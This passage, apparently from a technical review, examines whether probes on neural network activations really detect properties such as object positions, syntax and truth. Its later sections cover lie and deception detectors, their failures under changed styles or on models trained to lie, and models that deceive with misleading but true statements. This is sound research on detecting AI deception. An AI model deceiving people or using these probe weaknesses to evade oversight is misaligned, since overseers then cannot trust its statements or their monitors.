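$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x)$$

The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, as it does for any average of independent draws. Any property that meets the smoothness condition therefore has an accurate linear readout from a wide enough random layer. The proof shows that good weights exist, but it doesn't show that training a probe on a limited number of labelled examples can find them. Experiments are needed to measure how much random features help at realistic widths.

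### A linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Take a set of latents, the underlying quantities that generate the data, such as the positions of all the objects in a scene. Rescale and combine them so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and call the result $\tilde{z}$. The network has a linear world model of these latents, with residual level $\sigma^2$, if

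$$h(x) = W\tilde{z}(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2\,\|W\|_F^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the latents. The quantity $\|W\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$, is the variance that the latents account for. So $\sigma^2$ limits how much other variation there is by comparison. At $\sigma^2 = 0$ the vector contains nothing except a linear image of the latents. The definition describes a scale more than a yes-or-no property, since a large enough $\sigma^2$ admits almost anything.

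They propose three diagnostics to place a network on this scale.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the vector from the latents. Its score is $R^2$, the share of variance that the predictions explain. If a vector contains $k$ uncorrelated latents with variance 1 and $M$ unrelated entries with variance $s^2$, an ordinary (forward) probe has an $R^2$ of 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is

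$$\frac{k}{k + s^2 M}$$

With two latents and 998 unrelated entries of equal variance, that is 0.002. There is also a ceiling, because $r$ independent latents can't explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, in order. Dividing by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures how closely the latents line up with the leading components. The experimenter rescales the first $r$ components to equal variance and calculates how much of their variance, on average, a linear function of the latents explains.

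The third diagnostic is transfer. The experimenter trains a probe under one condition, such as one style of drawing, and tests it under another.

### Trained and random networks in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics in a small simulation. They drew two latents at random between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a two-layer network. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others to output the latents through a linear readout, with or without weight decay.

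By a width of about 100, the random network's forward $R^2$ was close to 1, so a linear probe could no longer distinguish it from a trained network. Its reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2. At width 1,024, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.78 for those trained without it, although both had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000. This is probably because reading a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so penalizing those weights pushes the latents into directions with more variance.

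The random network's first two components contained only 25% of the variance, which capped its reverse $R^2$ at 0.25. Its score of about 0.2 was therefore roughly four fifths of the maximum, and its spectral concentration at this width was 0.71. These results show that the random network's main axes were already mostly linear in the latents. Its reverse $R^2$ was low because most of its variance was spread over hundreds of smaller components. The definition of a linear world model requires the main axes to account for most of the variance, which they did not do in the random network.

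### Pretrained vision networks

To test networks trained on real images, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a Western style, and probed for 12 position coordinates. The table gives averages over the two styles, with the pretrained network's result before the slash and an untrained copy's after it. DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images and comes in small (S), medium (B) and large (L) versions. CLIP learned to match images with captions. The last column is the correlation between the true positions and those predicted by a probe trained on the other style.

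| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
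| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Pretraining raised the transformers' reverse $R^2$ about tenfold but left it far below 1. The larger DINOv3 models had slightly better forward scores but lower reverse scores, so positions could be decoded slightly better even though they accounted for less of the vector. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, pretrained networks reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained ones. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks lie between random features and a linear world model.

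Their transfer results are less consistent. They call transfer the strongest signal for DINOv3-B, but an untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its pretrained version.

A linear probe on the raw pixels of small versions of the same drawings reached a forward $R^2$ of 0.995, and the latents reached 42% of the ceiling, more than in DINOv3-B, even though raw pixels contain nothing learned about people or animals. The problem was worse on three simpler image collections. On dSprites, which shows a single shape on a plain background, DINOv3-B had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.09, compared with 0.61 for its untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position, size and colour determine most of the pixels in such images, so an untrained network that stays close to its input scores highly. They therefore treat the diagnostics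 as necessary conditions, which can rule out a linear world model but not establish one.

The scores also depend on how the experimenter encodes the latents. For DINOv3-B on the 3D Shapes dataset, pretraining lowered the reverse $R^2$ by 0.56 under one encoding and raised it by 0.08 under another.

### Does variance matter to the network?

A direction with little variance can still have a large effect, because the next layer can multiply it by large weights. For example, a vector might have two unrelated entries, $z$ with variance 1 and $10\eta$ with variance 100. The reverse $R^2$ for $z$ is then 1/101, or about 0.01. If we divide the second entry by 100 and multiply the next layer's weights on it by 100, the network's outputs and the best accuracy a linear probe can reach stay the same, but the reverse $R^2$ rises to about 0.99. The reverse $R^2$ therefore depends partly on scaling that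 doesn't change what the network computes.

Scale isn't entirely arbitrary in a trained network. Weight decay penalizes some scales more than others, as the simulation showed, and noise more easily obscures a direction with little variance. But the standard doesn't suit a general-purpose model well. A language model has to represent thousands of things, so no single one can account for most of the variance. A feature that is rarely active will account for very little, however important it is when it appears. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their variance-based measures underweight such features, and they don't expect pretrained networks to have linear world models of factors that someone else picked.

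Some evidence suggests that prominence follows a model's computation. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a language model evaluate 256 nested logical expressions step by step. For each part of an expression, they grouped the model's vectors by whether that part was true, and calculated how many random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups linearly. Separating 256 arbitrarily labelled points would take about 128 dimensions, according to the counting theorem that explains how much a linear probe can memorise. Groups with a wide gap between them need far fewer.

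The groups became much easier to separate just before the model wrote down the value of that part. The gap between them then shrank, and it widened again by a smaller amount when the calculation required the value for a larger part. Linear probes remained accurate long after the first peak, which showed that the value was still retrievable. But their accuracy did not reflect the changes in the gap, which closely tracked the steps of the calculation. This correlation doesn't show that the model depends on the wider gap.

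### Choosing probes by symmetry

Reverse predictivity, unlike forward linear probing, violates Lee and Kondor's rule that a probe's results should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

One of their experiments shows what goes wrong with a family of probes that breaks the rule. They created a target that depends on products of entries in a 64-dimensional vector and fitted two quadratic probes to it. One could use every product of two entries, and the other kept only the 50 most useful terms. Then they changed the coordinates at random 20 times, which left the information in the vector unchanged. They could rewrite the full probe exactly each time, apart from an error of at most about $10^{-11}$. The sparse probe, restricted to the same 50 terms in the new coordinates, fell to an $R^2$ of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the average.

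If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the weight vectors of several linear probes, any change to $h$ that keeps $Wh$ the same leaves all the probes' outputs unchanged. Lee and Kondor remove the directions of such changes before comparing models. They trained 11 probes for properties such as toxicity and sentiment on Qwen2.5-7B, then used unlabelled texts to learn a linear map from Mistral 7B's activations to the remaining directions. Without any labels for Mistral, the transferred probes ranked a toxic text above a non-toxic one 93% of the time. The corresponding figures were 97% for sentiment and 67% for jailbreak attempts. An untrained model was near chance on four of the five properties they tested.

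The restriction lowered scores for properties outside the set of probes. In a version with eight probes, none for privacy violations, a privacy probe transferred to Mistral scored 0.68 when the transfer used only the directions those eight probes measured, and 0.93 when it used a map between the full vectors. Mistral's vectors contained the information, mostly in directions that the eight probes didn't measure.

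These results suggest that Qwen and Mistral arrange some properties in linearly related ways. The results don't follow from Lee and Kondor's theorem, which covers networks with identical outputs, because the two models produce different outputs.

### Features on a circle

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions and examined the vectors rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle, and the months around another.

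By their definition, such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature. No rotation of the plane splits it into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. It is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, and many people would consider it compatible with the linear representation hypothesis.

A linear probe's performance in that plane depends on what it is trained to predict. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, a probe can classify every day correctly by giving each day a score that is highest in that day's direction. Its perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the days form a circle. A linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.66, because Sunday is next to Monday. No linear probe in the plane can separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days, because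 the two groups alternate.

Lee and Kondor tested an artificial version of that last problem, with $2N$ points around a circle and alternating labels. The four-point case is exclusive or again. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, polynomial probes of degree below $N$ scored at chance, while probes of degree $N$ scored at least 98.5% on held-out points.

An angle encoded as a point on a circle also gets a low reverse score. Suppose a vector consists only of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where the angle $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The vector represents the angle perfectly, yet its reverse $R^2$ for $\theta$ is 0.30. The score is 1 if the experimenter uses the sine and cosine as the latents instead of $\theta$. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics give a faithful curved encoding a low score.

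Vectors arranged in a circle do not necessarily represent a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle respects continuous time, since mentioning an early or late hour shifts a day's vector towards the neighbouring day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that paired each of the seven days with 22 different hours. It found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane, so the model represented the time of day in other directions. Vectors from ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days, leaving the arcs between them nearly empty.

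The evidence favours seven separate states, one for each day of the week, that lie in a circle. A curve through them shows their order, but the points between the days don't seem to represent anything.

### A non-linear probe for syntax

Hewitt and Manning's linear probe for syntax trees measures the distance between words $i$ and $j$ as $r = \|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$, where training chooses the matrix $B$ so that these distances match those in the tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced $r$ with a distance $d$ based on a radial basis function (RBF):

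$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the distance levels off. The new probe has the same number of weights as the old one, so its extra accuracy couldn't come from having more of them. On multilingual BERT, it recovered more of the links in the syntax tree in all six languages tested. In English the share rose from 58.0% to 62.8%, and in Tamil from 48.5% to 57.0%. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes some of its syntax non-linearly, perhaps because the RBF formula resembles the one for attention. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design of these probes and also found the RBF version more effective than the linear one.

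However, the inference from White and colleagues' result doesn't hold. In their formula, $d$ always increases with $r$, so both distances rank the pairs of words in the same order. The probe builds its tree by linking words to their closest neighbours until the whole sentence is connected, so the tree depends only on that order. With the same matrix $B$, the two probes therefore recover the same tree.

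The improvement must come from training, which found a better $B$ with the new distance. White and colleagues suggest that, because $d$ levels off, training gives less weight to words that are far apart in the tree and more to direct links. This also fits their other measure, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances for all pairs, which rose in three languages and fell in the other three. The experiment shows that the original probe's training was not ideal for recovering trees, but it does not settle whether BERT's syntax is non-linear.

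### Storage by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a better candidate for non-linear storage. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A network has to hold all the symbols in one vector before it starts repeating them.

They expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To check, they learned a rotation of the vector and assigned the rotated entries to positions. They then replaced the entries for some positions with those from another sequence. If the assignment was right, the network should output the original sequence with only the symbols at those positions changed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each kind of edit worked.

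| Entries in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Storage by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Even the smallest networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly, although neither linear edit worked on them. Csordás and colleagues found that these networks stored the symbols at all positions along the same directions, but at a different scale for each position. To change the symbol at position $j$ from A to B, they added $s_j(e_B - e_A)$ to the vector, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are learned vectors for the symbols and $s_j$ is a scale that depends only on the position.

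Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 352 contains three digits at three scales. We can find the 3 by rounding down to the nearest hundred, then subtract 300 and find the 5 by rounding 52 down to the nearest ten. But no single weight and bias can turn every three-digit number into its middle digit.

The network's output layer is linear, so each symbol has to become linearly readable by the time the network outputs it. A linear probe would find the symbol at that point but might not find it earlier, in the stored sequence. Networks with enough capacity did have a separate subspace for each position. Editing by magnitude also worked on those networks, so the success of such edits doesn't rule out separate subspaces.

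### Superposition

A linear probe can also fail when every feature does have its own direction. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. The vector is

$$h = \sum_i f_i v_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given input. Taking the dot product with $v_1$ gives

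$$v_1 \cdot h = f_1 + \sum_{i \neq 1} f_i\,(v_1 \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature we want, and the rest is interference from the others.

Suppose five features share a plane, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each active feature has strength 1. If at most one feature is active at a time, the dot product with feature 1's direction, $v_1$, is 1 when feature 1 is active and at most 0.31 otherwise, so a linear probe can detect feature 1 without mistakes.

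If up to two features can be active at once, there are 16 possible combinations, including none active. Each gives a different vector, so a lookup table could recover the features perfectly. But a linear probe for feature 1 must fail on at least one combination. If $v_1$ is (1, 0), then the vector when features 2 and 5, the neighbours of feature 1, are both active is (0.62, 0). This point lies inside the triangle whose corners are feature 1 alone, features 1 and 3, and features 1 and 4. Any linear score that is positive at all three corners is also positive inside the triangle, so a probe that correctly detects feature 1 at the corners will wrongly report it as active when only features 2 and 5 are.

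Features interfere less in large models, which have many more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of around 1/64. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.16, so a probe can nearly always tell whether its feature is 0 or 1. With 1,000 active features, the interference is about 0.49, and mistakes become common. The linear representation hypothesis would be true of both models, so a failed linear probe doesn't refute it.

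### When a linear probe fails

A probe can score low because it had too little training data or poorly chosen training settings, so these are the first explanations to rule out. With a fixed penalty on large weights, Kutluozen and colleagues' probe on an untrained DINOv3-B had a forward $R^2$ of 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the score doubled to 0.66. The untrained network's vectors varied much less than the pretrained network's, so a probe needed larger weights to read them, which the fixed penalty discouraged.

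If a linear probe fails even with enough data and well-chosen settings, then no weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts these labels well on this dataset. The property is therefore not linearly represented there, in Lee and colleagues' sense. The network may still represent it in other terms, as the Othello network did, or on a curve, at several scales, or in superposition.

If an MLP probe succeeds on the same vectors, the information is there, but the result doesn't show which of these arrangements holds it. To find out, the experimenter has to test a specific alternative. Nanda did this by separating odd from even moves, and Csordás and colleagues did it by predicting which edit would change one stored symbol. When well-trained probes of several kinds all fail, it becomes more plausible that the information is absent, but it may still be arranged in a way that none of those probes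 could read.

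## Has the probe found the property or something that goes with it?

A linear probe can predict the labels accurately without detecting the property the experimenter had in mind. Training gives weight to any linearly available feature that helps predict the labels, including features that usually accompany the property. Choosing a simple probe doesn't prevent this, because it may be able to use an accompanying feature just as easily.

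Suppose an experimenter trains a probe on 1,000 statements to tell true statements from false ones. One entry of each statement's vector is 1 when the two names in the statement are closely associated, like "Paris" and "France", and −1 when they aren't. Association matches the truth label for 950 of the statements. A probe that uses only this entry scores 95% in training and about 95% on held-out statements from the same source. On a new dataset where association and truth agree half the time, it scores 50%, which is chance. If the experimenter adds "not" to each of the original statements, every label flips but the associations stay the same, and the probe scores 5%.

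Nothing in the original dataset reveals the problem. Held-out accuracy is high, and a control task wouldn't help. The probe can't use one binary feature to memorise random labels, so it would do poorly on the control task and look highly selective.

### Correlates the probe does not need

A probe can use the correlate even when the property itself is available and predicts every label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen with classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training points. On separable data, logistic regression without a weight penalty approaches such a classifier if training continues long enough.

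Suppose each vector has an entry $p$ for the property and an entry $c$ for the correlate. The training points $(p, c)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ for true statements, and $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ for false ones. The sign of $p$ gives the right label every time. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only the property and has a margin of 1. With weights $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the scores of the two true points are

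$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.41, \qquad \frac{3-1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.41$$

and the false points have the same scores with a minus sign. The margin grows to 1.41, the largest possible, so training gives the correlate as much weight as the property. If the probe later receives a true statement at $(1, -2)$, its score is −0.71 and it answers "false".

The correlate only has to predict the labels of the points nearest the boundary. In this example, the points where $c$ has the wrong sign could make up 99% of the training data without changing the weights. But the lemma shows only that the correlate gets some weight, which may be too small to matter.

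Kumar and colleagues' experiments suggest that the distinction often matters. In one experiment, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and probes detected negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They first trained the classifier on data that gave it no reason to use negation. Then they repeatedly trained probes for negation and removed from the representation the directions the probes found. If the probes had found only negation, the classifier would have been unaffected. Instead, its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data. It did not fall to chance when the two were uncorrelated, so the damage came from the correlation and not just from removing many directions.

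Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score, which uses the examples where the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without negation words. It compares the probe's accuracy on these examples with that of a clean probe, whose training data all have the same main-task label:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}}\,\right|$$

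If the clean probe gets 90% of these examples right and the ordinary probe gets 60%, the score is 0.33. Calculating the score requires labels for the correlate, so the experimenter has to suspect a particular one first.

### Probes for truth

True statements tend to differ from false ones in other ways too, such as being more probable, being more commonly believed and pairing names that often occur together. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. The probes did well, which seemed to show that they had found something more general than facts about cities or animals.

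Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on Meta's language model LLaMA 30b and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes from three layers scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a topic left out of their training data, but 37% to 41% on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original topics, including scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes scored only 53% to 60% on the negated scientific facts.

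They conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. The below-chance scores support this, since a probe that had found nothing relevant would score about 50%. But a probe whose output didn't change when "not" was added would have scored about 18% on the negations. These probes scored higher, so they did respond to "not" somewhat. They were also MLPs with three hidden layers, so we can't infer from their failure how a linear probe would have done.

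Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested linear probes on LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also measured an obvious correlate of truth, the log probability that the largest model gave the text. For statements about cities, the correlation was 0.85. For the negated versions, it was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

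Averaging the probe's directions for plain and negated statements can reduce a correlate that changes sign between them. The paper's simplest probe uses the difference between the average vectors of true and false statements, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. Suppose truth contributes $t$ to this difference and association contributes $a$. The difference is then $t + a$ for plain statements and $t - a$ for negated ones, so the average of the two is $t$. The association cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both datasets.

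Training on statements and their opposites improved transfer. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored over 95% on Spanish translations in the two larger models. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes did well on translations, where truth and probability go together, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two are opposed. So the truth probes weren't detecting only probability. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that because their statements are uncontroversial, they can't show whether a probe detects truth or common belief.

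A forum report, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and tested each on 18 datasets. From the middle layers onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The probe that generalised best recovered 92.8% on average. These percentages may overstate how well the probes generalise, because if the best probe for a two-choice dataset is right 60% of the time, guessing recovers 83% of its accuracy. When commenters asked about this, the author replied that the best probes' accuracies had seemed sensible but were missing from the report.

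### Transfer across datasets and kinds of lie

Recent studies have tested linear probes on newer models and more varied data. Most report the AUROC, which is how often a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

Whether a truth probe works on negated facts depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Held-out accuracy on simple facts would have given an experimenter no reason to avoid the early layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found that negation and a change of corpus hurt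 truth probes in medical question answering, while a change of register left the truth direction largely intact.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. Probes trained on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on lies told in a setting where lying was expected also failed to transfer to them, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

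A probe can fail on a second dataset even when the model's representations of that dataset contain the information the probe was trained to find. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another dataset, HaluEval, these probes had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47, but a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08.

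Training on several datasets together usually helps. When *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on all its kinds of truthfulness, they did well on all of them, and the paper concludes that general truth directions exist. Such a direction does exist in that case, but it may not correspond to a single feature of the model. If truth lies along $a$ in one dataset and along a perpendicular direction $b$ in another, a probe with weights $a + b$ works on both. Testing on a dataset left out of training gives better evidence. *The Confidence Manifold* trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, which improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models it tried. For Qwen2-7B, the gains were 31 and 28 points on two datasets, but the older GPT-2 models gained at most 5.

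A probe's success on a new dataset is less informative the more that dataset resembles the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish lies from honest answers in one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 in every case. The probe may still have learned a surface structure that the lies in all three subjects shared, as the paper acknowledges, because changing the subject does not remove such a structure.

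Training on more varied data can fix a weakness that the experimenter has already noticed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models performed poorly when the writing style changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that weren't in their training data.

A change in why the model lies may be harder to cover. In most deception datasets, the model lies because it was prompted to. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite. On prompted lies from 31 models, all four lie detectors tested did better on more capable models. Both activation probes did much worse on the models trained to lie. The only detector that still did well on them was a language model that judged the written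 reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison favours the judge, since Cooney selected the models partly because their reasoning revealed their beliefs.

### Comparing the probe with surface features

Another way to test for a correlate is to train a classifier on only the surface features of the text and see how well it predicts the same labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this classifier's score the floor. Garg trained such classifiers on the letter sequences and words in Marks and Tegmark's statements. They scored near chance on most of the datasets, but reached 99% on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" statements. A statement that begins "ninety-five is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. High probe accuracy within either dataset is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

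Garg also trained the surface classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes.

| Training data | Test data | Surface features | Probe, LLaMA-2 13B | Probe, LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
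| Larger than | Smaller than | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for Marks and Tegmark's claim, because wording did not help predict truth and the probes were almost perfect. In the last row, the surface classifier got every statement wrong, because a large first number makes "larger than" statements true and "smaller than" statements false. The 13B model's probe did almost as badly, so it had probably learned which numbers were large. Training on both datasets removes that cue, and a probe trained this way transferred to translations. In the third row, the larger model's probe did much worse with negation, so a larger model does not guarantee a better probe.

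Surface features can also be moves in a game. For the Othello network, Garg built a classifier that used which player had placed each disc but ignored all flips. It predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the network. When the labels were "mine", "yours" or "empty", the classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. So only the linear probe's score on these relative labels is evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

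To compare results across tasks, Garg calculates how much of the gap between the floor and a ceiling the probe closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

where the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. The result depends on which surface features the experimenter includes and on how well the classifier learns from them.

### A worked design

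*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that ruling out surface differences can take a lot of work. The paper tests whether a linear probe can detect that a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe has to separate suspect items from reference items the model has not seen. If the two sets differ in any other way, the probe can use that difference instead.

Texts that a model was trained on often differ in other ways from texts it was not trained on. WikiMIA, a popular test set for detecting training data, contrasts Wikipedia text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. A classifier that used only surface features, such as context-free word embeddings, letter sequences and text length, separated the two with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. On training and validation texts from the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, it scored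 between 0.490 and 0.521, where guessing would score 0.5.

Braun's design has these steps:

1. Make the sets exchangeable, so that nobody could tell from an item's text which set it belongs to. The surest way is to split one pool of items at random before training the model. If the surface classifier beats chance clearly, the design gives no verdict.
2. Take the activations before the answer appears. Otherwise, the probe might detect that the model finds the answer easy.
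3. Measure how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, instead of how high it is. Surface differences are already present in the word embeddings, whereas a memory of the item should appear in later layers.
4. Build a placebo by splitting the unseen reference items into two groups that differ on the surface about as much as the real sets do. Any change across layers in the placebo can't come from memorisation, so subtract it.
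5. Shuffle the labels many times, refit the probe each time, and count how often the result is as large as the real one.

With $A_\ell$ as the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}$ as its accuracy on the placebo, the test statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

Because the weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, adding the same amount to the accuracy at every layer changes nothing.

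Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's is simpler, but it can raise false alarms when there are many surface features. Braun tried this on simulated data without contamination, using a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 surface features and 99% with 1,200. The larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell and the probe seemed to have an advantage. Any comparison with a surface baseline, including Garg's, has this problem if the baseline classifier is poorly trained.

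On two Pythia models, all four tests with Pile texts were negative. Both tests on WikiMIA gave positive statistics, but the sets weren't exchangeable, so Braun drew no conclusion from them. He then used a model whose developers had added randomly chosen test items from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, to its training data. This was a fair test because the surface classifier was close to chance, at 0.508 to 0.515.

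One of the four PIQA comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075. It involved items that the model had seen 7 times, while the comparisons for items seen 50 times were not significant, although a memory effect should be stronger with more repetitions. The placebo also depended on how Braun split the reference items. When he repeated the split eight times, the placebo varied more than the shuffled-label results did. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, so no comparison showed contamination. The model may still carry some trace of the items, since in simulations the test reliably detected only effects of roughly one to two accuracy points or more.

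### Detecting a property and claiming that the model encodes it

How much of this work is necessary depends on what the probe is for. If association and truth agree 95% of the time in deployment, a detector that uses association is right 95% of the time, and its users may not care why. But an experimenter who claims that the model encodes truth has to rule out association and any other plausible explanation for the probe's accuracy.

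Earlier researchers trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's surface classifiers scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations, which language models had written to reveal those attributes. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether Llama has a model of its users. When Garg trained the surface classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so a detector that relied on surface cues might also be less accurate with real users.

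People who build detectors therefore also need to test them under held-out conditions that resemble deployment. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains lie probes on four language models and tests them on types of lie missing from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception instead of one universal probe.

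A detector also has to be better than simpler alternatives. Anthropic reported that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even for models that researchers had trained to lie. The best technique it tried, also a prompted classifier, reached 0.88.

Even a perfect probe for truth could fail to detect deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) points out that a model can deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false, and finds that some models do this reliably. A probe for falsehoods would not be expected to flag such statements. This isn't a fault in the probe if the goal is to study how a model represents truth.

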